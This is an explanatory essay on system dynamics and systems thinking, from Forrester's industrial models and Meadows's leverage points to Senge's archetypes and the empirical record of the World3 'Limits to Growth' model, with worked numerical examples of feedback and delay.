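# Systems thinking: from Forrester and Meadows to sociotechnical AI risk

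## What is systems thinking, and how do feedback and delay produce behaviour?

Systems thinking tries to explain why a company, city, ecosystem or economy behaves as it does. Its practitioners look for causes in how the system's parts affect one another before considering outside events or any one person's conduct. The term covers several schools, but much of what general readers know of it comes from system dynamics, a method of simulating such systems on a computer that the engineer Jay Forrester began developing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1956. Members of his circle wrote two bestsellers: *The Limits to Growth* (1972), on population and industry on a finite planet, and Peter Senge's management book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990).

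Donella Meadows, lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, introduced the idea to students with a Slinky, a toy made of a long, loose spring. When she held it from above and took away her other hand from beneath it, it bounced up and down. She did the same with its box, and nothing happened. Removing the hand starts the bouncing, but the spring bounces because of how it is built. In *Thinking in Systems*, a primer that colleagues published after her death, Meadows (2009) applied the same reasoning to market economies, attributing their booms and recessions to their structure rather than to political leaders.

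### From gun mounts to factories

Forrester worked on machines before he studied companies. During the Second World War he worked at MIT on servomechanisms, automatic controls that steer a device such as a radar antenna or gun mount by measuring its position and correcting the error. He then led the building of Whirlwind, MIT's first general-purpose digital computer, and of the computers for SAGE, the North American air defence system. In 1956 he moved to MIT's new management school, with a year free to decide what an engineer might do there. General Electric gave him a problem to work on. Its household appliance factories would run three or four shifts at one time, then lay off half the workforce a few years later. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalled asking how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, then working out the consequences week by week in a notebook,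 with columns for inventories, employees and orders. He found that employment could swing even when incoming orders stayed constant. A strategy+business profile of Forrester, *The Prophet of Unintended Consequences*, compares the pattern to a servo-driven gun that overshoots its target, overcorrects, and misses on the other side. Forrester published the case in 1958 and the founding book of the field, *Industrial Dynamics*, in 1961.

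According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, the notebook calculation showed that the instability came from the firm's internal structure and not from the business cycle. Forrester's own account supports the narrower claim that the company's rules were enough to produce swings by themselves. A calculation with constant orders cannot show how much of the actual swing those rules produced.

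### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is a quantity that accumulates or drains over time, such as the water in a bathtub. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock, such as the gallons per minute through the tap or the drain. If S is the stock, its rate of change is

dS/dt = inflow − outflow.

Meadows's example is a tub holding 50 gallons of water that drains at 5 gallons a minute. If someone opens the tap to 5 gallons a minute after five minutes, the level stays at 25 gallons for as long as both flows continue. Opening the tap further or closing the drain a little would raise it. Meadows observed that people tend to forget about outflows, though burning less oil does as much for the remaining stock as finding more. Stocks change slowly even when a flow changes instantly, because filling and emptying take time.

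Feedback begins when the size of a stock affects its own flows. In a reinforcing loop the effect amplifies a change. A savings account is the usual case: more money earns more interest, which adds to the money. With a growth rate g,

dS/dt = gS,

and the stock doubles every ln 2/g years, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Hence the rule of thumb that doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in per cent, or ten years at 7%. Such growth looks almost like a straight line at first. Over twelve years, $100 becomes $126.82 at 2% interest and $313.84 at 10%, so five times the rate earns eight times the interest.

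A balancing loop counteracts a change and pulls a stock towards a goal. Hot coffee cools towards the temperature of the room, quickly while the gap is wide and more slowly as it narrows. If G is the goal and T the adjustment time,

dS/dt = (G − S)/T.

After a time T, about 63% of the gap has closed, and after another T, so has about 63% of what was left. In Meadows's example, a cup of coffee loses a tenth of the gap between its temperature and the room's each minute. In a room at 18°C, a cup at 100°C therefore cools by 8.2 degrees in the first minute and 7.4 in the second, and reaches about 53°C after eight minutes.

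Most stocks have several loops acting on them at once. Births add to a population in a reinforcing loop and deaths reduce it in a balancing one, so whether the population grows or shrinks depends on which loop is stronger. At the world's 2007 rates of 21 births and 9 deaths per thousand people, the net growth of 1.2% doubles the population in about 58 years. If deaths rose to 30 per thousand, the same structure would produce decline. Two balancing loops can also work against each other. A thermostat set to 18°C drives a furnace while heat leaks outdoors, and with the figures in Meadows's model (10°C outside, a tenth of the indoor-outdoor difference lost each hour) the room levels off near 17.3°C. It stays below 18°C because the furnace has to keep replacing the lost heat, and it runs only when the room is colder than the setting.

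A delay is the time between a change and its effect elsewhere in a loop. For example, if a shower has a long pipe between the mixer and the head, someone who finds the water cold can keep turning up the heat before the first adjustment takes effect, and then the water scalds them.

To keep track of such structures, practitioners draw causal loop diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to those it affects. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. When soil erodes, for example, more erosion leaves fewer plants (minus), more plants mean more roots (plus), and more roots mean less erosion (minus). A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs and balancing if it has an odd number. This one has two, so it is reinforcing, and erosion leads to more erosion.

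### A shop with a two-day delay

Suppose a shop manager wants 100 items in stock, and customers have been buying 10 a day. Sales then rise to 12 a day and stay there. The manager notices at once, and each day she orders 12 items to match the new sales, plus a fraction k of any shortfall she sees on the shelf. Today's order counts towards the stock three days from now, two days later than it would without a delay.

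With k = 0.5, the stock first falls from 100 to 98 and then 96, because the two orders already on their way are for only 10 items each. The next order, which she placed while the shelf was still full, is for 12, and the stock stays at 96. Then the larger orders of 13, 14 and 14 arrive and raise the stock to 97, 99 and 101. The last of these suited the stock of 96 she saw when she placed it, but by the time it arrived, earlier orders had nearly filled the gap. The stock goes on rising to 102.5 and 103, then falls to a low just under 98 on day 13 and settles in smaller and smaller swings.

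Once the old orders have arrived, the 12 items sold each day cancel the 12 in the standing order, and only the correction is left. If x(t) is the gap between stock and target on day t,

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−2).

Each correction thus depends on a gap that is two days out of date. How much harm this does depends on k:

| Day | Stock, k = 0.1 | Stock, k = 0.5 | Stock, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
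| 2 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 4 | 96.2 | 97 | 97.6 |
| 6 | 97.0 | 101 | 104 |
| 8 | 97.7 | 103 | 105.3 |
| 10 | 98.3 | 101.3 | 97.3 |
| 12 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 91.5 |
| 14 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| 16 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 111.1 |

Up to k = 4/27, about 0.15, the stock returns without overshooting. From there to about 0.62 it overshoots, but the swings die away. Above 0.62 each swing is larger than the one before, until the manager's orders fall to zero and she can't cut them any further.

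Being more patient would work, but her rule also leaves out the goods already on order. Suppose she added those to the stock on the shelf and compared the total with 124, which is the 100 she wants plus two days' sales in transit. Then even k = 0.8 would bring the shelf to 99.2 on day 3 and up to 100 with no overshoot.

Meadows's car dealer has the same trouble with more delays. The dealer keeps ten days' worth of sales on the lot, which is 200 cars at 20 a day. She averages sales over five days to judge demand, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for the factory to deliver. When demand rises to 22 cars a day, her inventory oscillates, so she decides to react faster. Averaging sales over two days instead of five changes little and, if anything, makes the swings slightly worse. Correcting the shortfall over two days instead of three makes them much worse.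 Correcting it over six days reduces them.

The shop's equation accounts for these results fairly well. Correcting over two, three or six days amounts to a k of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/6. When the delay is five days instead of two, the largest k at which swings still die away drops from 0.62 to about 0.28, so a k of 1/3 is too large but 1/6 is not. As long as there are cars to sell, sales do not depend on the inventory, so the delay from averaging sales is outside the feedback loop and shortening it has little effect.

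### Why social systems mislead intuition

Forrester (1971) drew a much broader conclusion from models of this kind in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, a paper based on his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He argued that people learn about cause and effect from simple systems and then misapply the lesson to complex ones. Touching a hot stove, for example, teaches them that causes are close to their effects in time and place. In a system with many loops, the cause of a problem may lie much earlier and in another part of the system, while a nearby symptom looks like the cause. He argued that most policies change very little because they target the symptom. In the shop, the surplus on day 8 similarly comes from orders that the manager placed days earlier, when the shelf was short.

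Forrester also held that social systems have a few points where a small change has a large effect, that these points are rarely where people expect, and that people who find one will probably change it in the wrong direction. The car dealer made this mistake with her reaction time. Forrester's own example was low-income housing. His model of a city led him to think that a struggling city should have less of it.

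His remaining claim was that the short run and the long run often conflict: a policy that brings quick improvement usually degrades the system later, and one that works in the long run may make things worse at first. The three ordering rules illustrate this conflict. On day 5, the stock is back at 100.8 with k = 0.8, 99 with k = 0.5, and 96.6 with k = 0.1. A manager judging by that day's results would choose k = 0.8, the only rule of the three that never settles.

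Forrester wrote "most" and "usually", but his examples show only that these patterns can occur, not that they are the rule. They came from his own models of companies, a city and the world, and he gave no count of policies that had failed or succeeded. His company cases are the most concrete. The strategy+business profile describes a maker of electronic components that protected itself against downturns by hiring only once it had a large backlog of orders. Deliveries slowed, customers left, orders fell, and management grew even more cautious about hiring. The remedy was a steady workforce and a larger inventory.

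### Simulating a system and talking about one

All three columns of the table share one causal loop diagram, a single balancing loop with a delay. Someone can reason from the diagram, without calculating, that the stock may overshoot. Whether it will return gradually, oscillate with shrinking swings or oscillate with growing swings depends on the numbers and has to be calculated.

Forrester's main argument for using computers was that, in his experience, people describe their surroundings and their own decision rules fairly accurately but misjudge what follows when the rules interact. When modellers build a group's own assumptions into a program, the program usually behaves differently from how the group expected. He therefore thought the social sciences suffered less from a shortage of data than from an inability to see the consequences of what people already knew.

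Forrester thought little of systems thinking without models. Richmond (1994), in *System Dynamics/Systems Thinking*, quotes his estimate that it gets one "less than 5 percent" of the way to a genuine understanding, with the rest coming from building models and running them. Barry Richmond, whose company made the modelling software STELLA, preferred a wider definition of systems thinking that included simulation, so the two disagreed partly about what the term covers. But Richmond also thought that a sketch of stocks and flows could help a good deal without a computer. He described doctors who kept trying to raise the self-esteem of alcoholic patients, only to see it sink again. They had not considered slowing its loss until he drew it as water draining from a bathtub. He had also watched a group of educators list everything that affects learning until their causal loop diagram was too tangled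 to use. A consulting firm that was losing its best people did need a simulation. When Richmond's team simulated the firm's own targets for growth, promotion and departures, the managers saw that these would produce a staff with far too many people at the top.

One weakness of simulation is that a computer works out the consequences of a bad guess as accurately as those of a good one. Forrester believed that estimates based on judgement were enough to get a model running, and that the model would then show which numbers needed more care. *Fons et origo* (Lane, 2022), a history of the reception of *Industrial Dynamics*, recounts how the reviewer A. Battersby called this a "dangerous doctrine" in 1963. The shop example partly supports both views. Whether k is 0.3 or 0.4 hardly matters, because the stock overshoots and settles either way. But between 0.6 and 0.65 the swings go from dying out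 to growing, and a manager would have to check her past orders to know which to expect.

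## How did Meadows, Senge and later popular books turn the models into advice?

Few people who run a company or a town will build a simulation before they act. Richmond (1990), in *Systems Thinking*, complained that after some thirty years he and other modellers had done far too little to pass their skills on to everyone else. Meadows and Senge, who had both studied modelling at MIT, tried to give readers something they could use without a computer. Meadows ranked the places where people can change a system, and Senge described problems that recur in many organisations.

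### Meadows's twelve places to intervene

Meadows's list began at a meeting in the 1990s about the new rules of world trade. She thought people were inventing a huge system with no idea how it would behave, and that the safeguards they proposed were puny. She wrote nine places to intervene on a flip chart, from weakest to strongest. Her article about them, *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), appeared in *Whole Earth* magazine, and Nonprofit Quarterly later reprinted it.

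In an expanded paper of 1999, Meadows lengthened her list of leverage points from nine to twelve, with number 12 the weakest. She gave separate places to delays, which she had first discussed under numbers, and buffers, which she had discussed under material stocks. She also counted the former item zero, a closing remark about not clinging to any world view, as one of the twelve. The list later became a chapter of her book *Thinking in Systems*.

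| Rank | Place to intervene | One of Meadows's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as taxes and standards | The minimum wage |
| 11 | Buffers: stocks large enough to absorb shocks | Calcium in soil, which neutralises acid rain |
| 10 | Physical layout of stocks and flows | Hungarian roads that all ran through Budapest |
| 9 | Delays, relative to the pace of change | The years it takes to build a power station |
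| 8 | Strength of balancing loops | Pollution taxes |
| 7 | Strength of reinforcing loops | Birth rates |
| 6 | Information flows | An electricity meter in the front hall |
| 5 | Rules | Limits on a president's terms |
| 4 | Power of a system to reorganise itself | Biological evolution |
| 3 | Goals | Ronald Reagan's aim of getting government off people's backs |
| 2 | Paradigm: the shared beliefs behind the goals | "Growth is good" |
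| 1 | Power to step outside any paradigm | Accepting that no world view is simply true |

Suppose that factories line a river, and that their output and waste both grow by 7% a year. A regulator could act on a number by making every factory cut its waste per tonne of product by 20%. Total waste would drop from 100 units a year to 80, but return to 100 in a little over three years and reach 157 after ten. The regulator could instead act on the reinforcing loop in which profits pay for new factories, which earn more profits. If a tax on new plants halved the growth rate to 3.5%, waste would keep rising from 100, but after about seven years it would be lower than under the 20% cut, and after ten it would be 141. With neither measure, it would be 197 after ten years.

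Acting on information would mean publishing what each factory discharges. Meadows cites as evidence a 1986 US requirement that factories publicly report their releases of hazardous air pollutants. It set no limits or fines, but she reports that emissions had dropped 40% by 1990. A new rule might require each factory to draw its water from just downstream of its own waste pipe. A change of goal might lead a regional authority to judge itself by whether people can swim in the river instead of by factory output. A change of paradigm, in which people stopped thinking of rivers as drains, would go further still.

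Meadows supported the order with experience and examples, not with measurements comparing one place to intervene with another. She described the list as a distillation of decades of analysis by many people. The pollution figure has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of publicity from anything else that changed in those years. Her electricity meter example is a story she had heard, in which households with the meter in the front hall used 30% less electricity than those with it in the basement. Her two accounts of the flip chart also differ in their order, with material flows above both kinds of feedback loop in the 1999 paper and below them in the 1997 article.

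Meadows called the order of her leverage points "slithery", said that every item had exceptions, and denied that the list was a recipe. She also thought that the stronger a leverage point is, the more the system resists changing it. A strong point that nobody can change may therefore be less useful than a weak one that a regulator can change right away.

The exception for numbers is a bigger problem. Meadows guessed that about 95% of people's attention goes to numbers, and held that changing them rarely changes how a system behaves. But she excepted numbers that set off something higher on the list, such as an interest rate that controls the growth of a reinforcing loop. For the shop manager with the two-day delay, lowering k from 0.8 to 0.5 turned growing swings into shrinking ones. Here k is both a number (item 12) and the strength of a balancing loop (item 8). The tax on new plants is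 ambiguous in the same way. If every number that changes a system's behavior is reclassified as a higher item, no case can count against the claim that numbers are weak.

Meadows lists standards among the numbers that she considers weak places to intervene, but a limit on total waste rather than waste per tonne would keep the river at 80 units permanently and work better than both of the other measures. She might have replied that such a limit is a rule, not a number. But her own classification is not much clearer, because she listed the downstream water intake under information when it could also count as a rule.

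The shop example also gives the ranking some support. Once the manager counted the goods already on order, which is a change in information, even k = 0.8 caused no overshoot. A proper test would apply several kinds of intervention to the same system and compare their effects and costs. In 2017 David Abson and other sustainability researchers regrouped the twelve places as parameters, feedbacks, design and intent, and argued that policy concentrates on the weaker ones. They built on Meadows's order without testing it.

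### Forrester's case against subsidised housing

The 1999 paper also gave subsidised housing as an example of a leverage point that governments had pushed the wrong way. Meadows took the example from Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969) and concluded that the less subsidised housing a city has, the better off the city is, including its poor residents.

Forrester's model has nine main stocks: three kinds of business, three of housing and three classes of people, the poorest of whom he called the underemployed. In a 250-year run described in The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer From the Computer* (1971), the city takes about a century to fill its land and later stagnates. Forrester then tried four programmes on the stagnant city: jobs for the underemployed, job training, subsidies for welfare and education, and low-cost housing. According to Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, all four brought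 some short-term improvement but then made conditions worse than before.

In Forrester's model, new low-cost housing attracts poor people from elsewhere until the city is no more attractive than its surroundings. The housing also occupies land that employers could have used, so more people compete for fewer jobs. Forrester proposed demolishing slum housing to make room for new businesses.

Critics objected above all that a city can look healthier simply because its poor residents have left. Forrester answered that the poor would gain too, because new businesses would hire them and they could move up into better work. Rider (1972), in *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City*, gave this claim a rough test by starting from Forrester's model and building an economic model of New York's housing market, with city data on rents, operating expenses and returns on capital. In the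 model, restricting construction and demolishing slums drove poor people out because they could no longer find adequate homes, but did little for jobs or upward mobility.

In *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics*, Jarzynka and Richardson (2006) challenged the assumptions in Forrester's model. Forrester had put all low-income housing into one stock, so a new subsidised flat counted the same as a decaying tenement, and he had left out racism. Jarzynka and Richardson also used Detroit to question his assumption about how much land was available, which matters because housing can crowd out employers only where land is short.

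Meadows responded that cities had since begun to tear down the big housing projects. The demolitions suggest that the projects failed, but poor construction or neglect could explain that as easily as Forrester's feedback loops. Forrester's model and Rider's both predict that a city with less cheap housing will have fewer poor residents. They differ on whether the poor end up better off, which is the point Meadows's example depends on.

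### Senge's five disciplines

Senge wrote *The Fifth Discipline* for managers. According to *Peter Senge and the learning organization* (Smith, 2001), it sold more than a million copies and made its central idea, the "learning organisation", a common phrase in business. Senge used the term for an organisation whose members keep extending their ability to create what they want.

He thought this took five disciplines, by which he meant skills that people practise and never finish learning. Personal mastery is knowing what one really wants while seeing the present honestly. Working with mental models means bringing hidden assumptions into the open and questioning them. A shared vision is a goal that people adopt because they want to, and team learning starts with conversations in which members suspend their assumptions and think together. Systems thinking is the fifth because it ties the others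 together. Managers who have an inspiring vision but don't understand the forces at work can't see how to achieve it, and they go on blaming conditions they helped create. Systems thinking also needs the other four, because managers who never question their assumptions will reject an analysis that contradicts them.

Senge compared his five disciplines with the five technologies combined in the DC-3, which in 1935 became the first airliner to cover its costs. The Boeing 247 had come out a year earlier with four of them, but without wing flaps it was unstable at take-off and landing, and its engineers had to fit a smaller engine. Boeing's engineers could see the effect of the missing part, but Smith found little concrete evidence that the five disciplines affected what organisations do, and very few organisations that resembled Senge's description.

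### Two archetypes, loop by loop

Senge used system archetypes to teach systems thinking without simulation. One is "limits to growth", which shares its name with the 1972 book but applies to any growth that runs into a constraint. In his example, a technology company's new products raise revenue, which pays for more engineers, who design more products. Every link is positive, so the loop is reinforcing. But more engineers need more managing, and that work falls on senior engineers, who then have less time for design. New products come out more slowly, which hurts revenue and slows hiring. This second loop has one negative link, so it is balancing.

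Senge's advice is to stop pushing on growth and look for what limits it. A standard equation for limited growth shows why. If S is the number of engineers, g the growth rate while the firm is small and L the number it can manage,

dS/dt = gS(1 − S/L).

If the firm starts with 50 engineers and has a limit of 400, it reaches 200 in about six and a half years when g is 30% a year, and in a little over three when g is 60%. In both cases it levels off at 400. The final size changes only if L changes, for example because the firm trains more managers. But the equation contains no delay, and a firm that noticed the overload late might hire well past the limit and then have to shrink.

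In the other archetype, "shifting the burden", a problem has both a quick remedy and a lasting one. A manager who has trouble with her staff, for example, can call in a personnel specialist to settle the matter, or she can slowly learn to handle such problems herself. Each remedy forms a balancing loop, since more trouble prompts more of the remedy, which reduces the trouble. But relying more on the specialist means she learns less (minus). Learning less means she has more trouble later (minus), and more trouble leads her to call the specialist more often (plus). The two minus signs cancel, so this third loop is reinforcing, and she becomes dependent on the specialist.

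The diagram doesn't show which remedy is the lasting one. The Systems Thinker's *Creating the World Anew* treats people's desire to feel effective as the problem, science and technology as the quick fix, and emotional and spiritual growth as the real solution. An engineer could draw the same loops with the labels swapped. *Systems Archetypes Basics* (2016), a workbook from the same publisher, credits Senge with bringing archetypes to managers and encourages learners to worry less about diagramming them "correctly". This is sensible advice for beginners, but it gives them no way to find out that they are wrong.

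### Power inside the firm

Caldwell (2012) argued in *Leadership and Learning* that Senge consistently neglects power and the everyday practices through which people would come to share leadership. Smith's criticism was milder: he accepted that Senge knew about office politics, but suspected him of wanting to transcend them through openness and a shared vision, as if disagreement were a fault in the organisation.

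The personnel example gives the critics some support. A personnel department may be happy for managers to keep calling, because its budget depends on them, but the diagram shows the managers' dependence as an unfortunate side effect that benefits nobody.

Senge came nearest to a reply in *Rethinking Leadership in the Learning Organization* (1996), where he argued that hierarchical authority is better at securing compliance than commitment. He quoted Bill O'Brien, a former head of Hanover Insurance, who had refused to make the company's values part of promotion reviews because people learn to game every reward system. This explains why a boss can't order people to learn, but it doesn't help much when two groups in a firm understand each other and want different things. Meadows dealt with power more directly. She told readers to look at a system's rules and at who controls them, and she complained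 that corporations had designed the trade system's rules for their own benefit.

The dispute is hard to settle partly because people disagree about what Senge proposed. Ortenblad (2007), in *Senge's many faces*, found that writers take different passages of Senge's book as his definition of a learning organisation, and feared that this would eventually undermine confidence in the concept.

### One model among three hundred

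In *Super Thinking* (2019), Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, and the statistician Lauren McCann collected more than three hundred "mental models", or recurring ideas that readers can use in different fields. One is systems thinking, which they define as attempting "to think about the entire system at once", as quoted in Sloww's *100+ Mental Models from Super Thinking*. They say this makes people more likely to notice interactions that would otherwise have unintended consequences. The book also covers diagrams of systems and related ideas such as Le Chatelier's principle and hysteresis.

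Le Chatelier's principle, which comes from chemistry, is that a system in equilibrium responds to a disturbance by shifting in a way that partly offsets it. This resembles a balancing loop and is a useful warning that a new policy may not have its full effect. But the principle applies to stable equilibria, and whether the shop has one depends on k and the delay, which the principle leaves out.

Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its history. If fertiliser turns a shallow lake murky, the water may stay murky even after the fertiliser inflow returns to its old level, because the plants that kept it clear have died. Someone who knows the word will at least ask whether undoing the cause will undo the damage, but they need measurements and a model of that lake to learn how far the inflow has to fall for the water to clear.

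Names like these are easy to learn and remember, and sometimes a good question is all people need, as when Richmond's doctors saw self-esteem drawn as a leaking bathtub. But Weinberg and McCann also say that the right models let people "bypass lower-level thinking". Doing so skips the step of working out the consequences, which is where Forrester thought people go wrong.

A long list of concepts also leaves the reader to choose which one applies. A fast-growing company might remind one person of a network effect, where each new user makes a product more valuable, and another of homeostasis, where a system resists change. The first person might spend more on growth, while the second might look for what holds it back. In system dynamics, the network effect is a reinforcing loop and homeostasis is a balancing loop, and a modeller would simulate both together to see which is stronger and when.

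Forrester wrote down the assumptions of *Urban Dynamics* as equations. The model may well have been wrong, but Rider could change the assumptions and rerun it, and Jarzynka and Richardson could object to a particular stock 37 years later. Saying only that subsidised housing "shifts the burden" gives critics much less to check.

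## Do the models forecast well, and does the training work?

Critics had plenty to check in World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*. It began with a sketch that Forrester made in 1970 on the flight home from a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group of industrialists, scientists and officials looking for new approaches to the world's problems. Forrester turned the sketch into a model called World2 and published it in *World Dynamics* in 1971. Meanwhile, his former student Dennis Meadows led a team that built a larger version, World3, for the Club.

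### World3 and its standard run

World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. A columnist translated the whole program into JavaScript for American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) and found about 150 equations. Of these, 12 calculate stocks and 21 calculate flows. The rest carry information through the model, as in the dozen or so steps that link spending on services to the death rate. Together the equations need more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

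*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) ran the model from 1900 to 2100. The standard run assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy works. In this run, population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, as it really did, and about 95% of the resources are still left in 1970. Then the mines run down, and industry has to spend more and more of its capital on extraction, until new investment no longer makes up for wear and tear. Industry shrinks, and so do farming and health care, which depend on it for fertiliser, energy and equipment. Population keeps rising for a while because of delays, such as the about fifteen years before a baby can become a parent, and then falls.

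The team had assumed a supply of resources that would last 250 years at 1970 rates of use. When they doubled it, growth continued only a little longer before pollution ended it. The reason is that use keeps growing. If it grows at a rate g, a supply that would last N years at today's rate lasts

T = ln(1 + gN)/g.

At 4% growth, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years and a 500-year supply lasts 76.

The Limits to Growth also tested better technology. One run combined doubled resources, heavy recycling, pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter, doubled crop yields and perfect birth control, and growth still ended before 2100. The pollution cut failed for the same reason the 20% cut on Meadows's river would. It happened only once, and industry kept growing until its output had quadrupled, which cancelled the cut.

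Meadows and colleagues insisted that none of these runs was a prediction and that the model was valid only until growth stops. Yet they concluded that if trends continued, the most probable result was a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industry. If the model is valid only until growth stops, it can't be used to predict how steep the decline will be.

### "Measurement without data"

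The Yale economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in 1973 in a paper he called a review of "measurement without data". He wrote that none of the model's variables or relationships came from real data or empirical studies. He told Willem Oltmans in *On Growth* (1974) that Forrester had assumed that population grows faster as people become richer, while almost every study had found that it grows more slowly. Under Forrester's assumption, the extra people use up the gains in income, and everyone ends up close to starvation. When Nordhaus let population growth slow down in a simplified version of the model, people became richer than ever before.

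Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had misused the curve. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the world models, quotes the reply in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018). The curve described the effect of living standards alone on birth rates, with food, crowding and pollution held constant, but Nordhaus had compared it with historical data from countries where other influences also changed. When Forrester's team ran the complete model, birth rates changed with income roughly as they had in the data.

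This is a good answer to the charge that the model contradicts the data, but it doesn't show that the curve is right, because other combinations of influences could produce the same pattern. Bardi also points out that Forrester used historical data to choose his constants, so "without data" was too strong. But Forrester had not estimated his equations statistically, as an economist would have.

Nordhaus also complained that World2 had no technical progress and no prices. He cited studies in which output per unit of input had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century, or 4- to 19-fold in total. If industry grows at 4% a year but the resources it needs per unit of output fall by 2% a year, total use grows at about 2%, and the 250-year supply lasts 90 years instead of 60. The supply lasts the full 250 years if the two rates are equal, and never runs out if total use shrinks by more than 0.4%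 a year. So a lot depends on whether efficiency can keep improving as fast as industry grows, and runs with one-off improvements, like those from 1972, can't test that.

Prices might help, because scarcity makes a material more expensive and gives firms a reason to save or replace it. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five commodities would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990, and he lost. The bet did not settle this point, although many people thought it had. Ehrlich had not worked on World3, which has no individual commodities, and he would have won over some other decades. Nordhaus himself thought that prices could not reliably protect clean air and water, which nobody owns.

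### Four scenarios, one past

The model's builders published updated versions in 1992 and 2004. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) gives dates from the baseline run of the first update. Food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades. Industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and then falls by about 4% a year, which would leave it more than 40% below its peak by 2025. Neither decline has happened. Food per person kept rising after 1994, and the International Monetary Fund estimates that total world output grew by about 3% in both 2024 and 2025. Total output includes services, so it is not the same as industrial output, but it could hardly have grown like this during an industrial collapse.

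Later comparisons have been kinder to the model. Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, a Harvard master's thesis, compared the 2004 version with data up to 2019. She published the work in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington. She used ten variables and four scenarios:

- Business as usual (BAU) continues historical trends and ends in collapse as resources run out.
- BAU2 has twice the resources and ends in collapse from pollution.
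- Comprehensive technology (CT) adds exceptionally fast innovation, whose rising costs lead to a moderate decline.
- Stabilised world (SW) adds a deliberate turn away from industrial growth, and welfare stays high.

For each variable, Branderhorst measured how far each scenario was from the latest data, how far its rate of change was from the real one, and the typical gap between scenario and data over the whole period. She accepted errors of up to 20% in the values and 50% in the rate of change. Graham Turner's earlier comparisons, using the 1972 version, had found BAU closest, and she expected the same. Instead, CT was the closest or joint closest for seven variables, BAU2 for six, BAU for four and SW for three.

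The gaps between the scenarios were small, however. This table gives some of her results for the latest year with data, with a minus sign where the scenario was too low:

| Gap from the data, % | BAU | BAU2 | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6 | −5 | −5 | −11 |
| Birth rate | −18 | −12 | −12 | −24 |
| Food per person | −13 | −12 | −11 | −8 |
| Human welfare | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ecological footprint | 15 | 19 | 18 | 13 |

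BAU2 and CT are almost identical here, although one ends in collapse and the other doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the data change the odds between two scenarios only if one of them made the data more likely:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(data given BAU2) / P(data given CT).

When both scenarios fit equally well, the fraction is 1, so someone who thought in 1990 that the two were equally likely should still have thought so in 2019. Branderhorst similarly notes that the scenarios diverge mainly after 2020 and that a few more years of data could change which one fits best. But she also calls the close fit a testament to World3's accuracy, which overstates the evidence. Population and output grew fairly steadily for decades, so a simple extrapolation might have fit well too. The important test is whether the model can predict a turning point.

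The model did much worse on rates of change, where a turning point first appears. Food per person was already falling in all four scenarios but still rising in the real world. Death rates had started to rise in the scenarios, but not in the data. Pollution, which causes the collapse in BAU2, was also a poor fit. The scenarios were about 20% too low when Branderhorst measured pollution by plastics and 59% too high when she used carbon dioxide.

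It is too early to judge Herrington's forecasts. The abstract of her published article, *Update to limits to growth* (2021), places a halt in welfare, food and industrial production in "the next decade or so" under both BAU2 and CT. Her summary for general readers, the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), places a halt in economic growth within two decades. BAU can be tested sooner, because its welfare levels stop rising around 2020 and collapse begins around 2030.

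In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2024, first published online in 2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues had a computer repeatedly adjust the model's parameters to fit the data better. The recalibrated model still overshot and collapsed in the coming decade, though most of the peaks were higher and a few years later. The largest changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry.

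This shows that collapse doesn't depend on the old parameter values, but the equations could still be wrong, because the team kept them and changed only the parameters. With so many parameters to adjust, a model can fit the past well for the wrong reasons. The blog post *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* compares world vehicle production with the recalibrated curve for industrial output. The curve implies a significant slump by 2025 at the latest, and vehicle production does not follow it. Vehicles are only one industry, but the growth in world output also conflicts with the curve. Collapse could still come a few years later, so this early evidence counts against the dates more than against the idea of limits.

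### Who decides what goes in the model?

Every modeller has to decide what to leave out. World3 treats coal, iron and diamonds as one resource, and pesticides and nuclear waste as one pollutant. It has a single world average for food, so it can't show a famine in one region and a surplus in another. It also leaves out wars, politics and prices. Through these choices, modellers partly decide which problems the model can show and which remedies people can test with it. *Limits to Modeling* (2024) adds that global models often lack transparency and leave out regional and cultural differences and the views of people the resulting policies would affect.

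Meadows and colleagues answered that everyone who makes a decision uses some model, usually one in their head, which also leaves things out. A written model at least lets critics change the assumptions, as Rider did with *Urban Dynamics*. Nordhaus's own 1992 growth model began without pollution and with a fixed amount of land.

It is a fair reply to anyone who wants a model without a boundary, but it doesn't defend any particular boundary. To defend one, a modeler has to move it and see whether the answer changes. In World3, the obvious thing to add is prices, because they could weaken the loop that causes the collapse in the standard run. But adding detail isn't always an improvement. The American Scientist columnist kept finding things to refine, such as separate health services for the young and the old, and wondered where one would stop. Nordhaus preferred very small models because he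 thought nobody could understand one with 43 variables.

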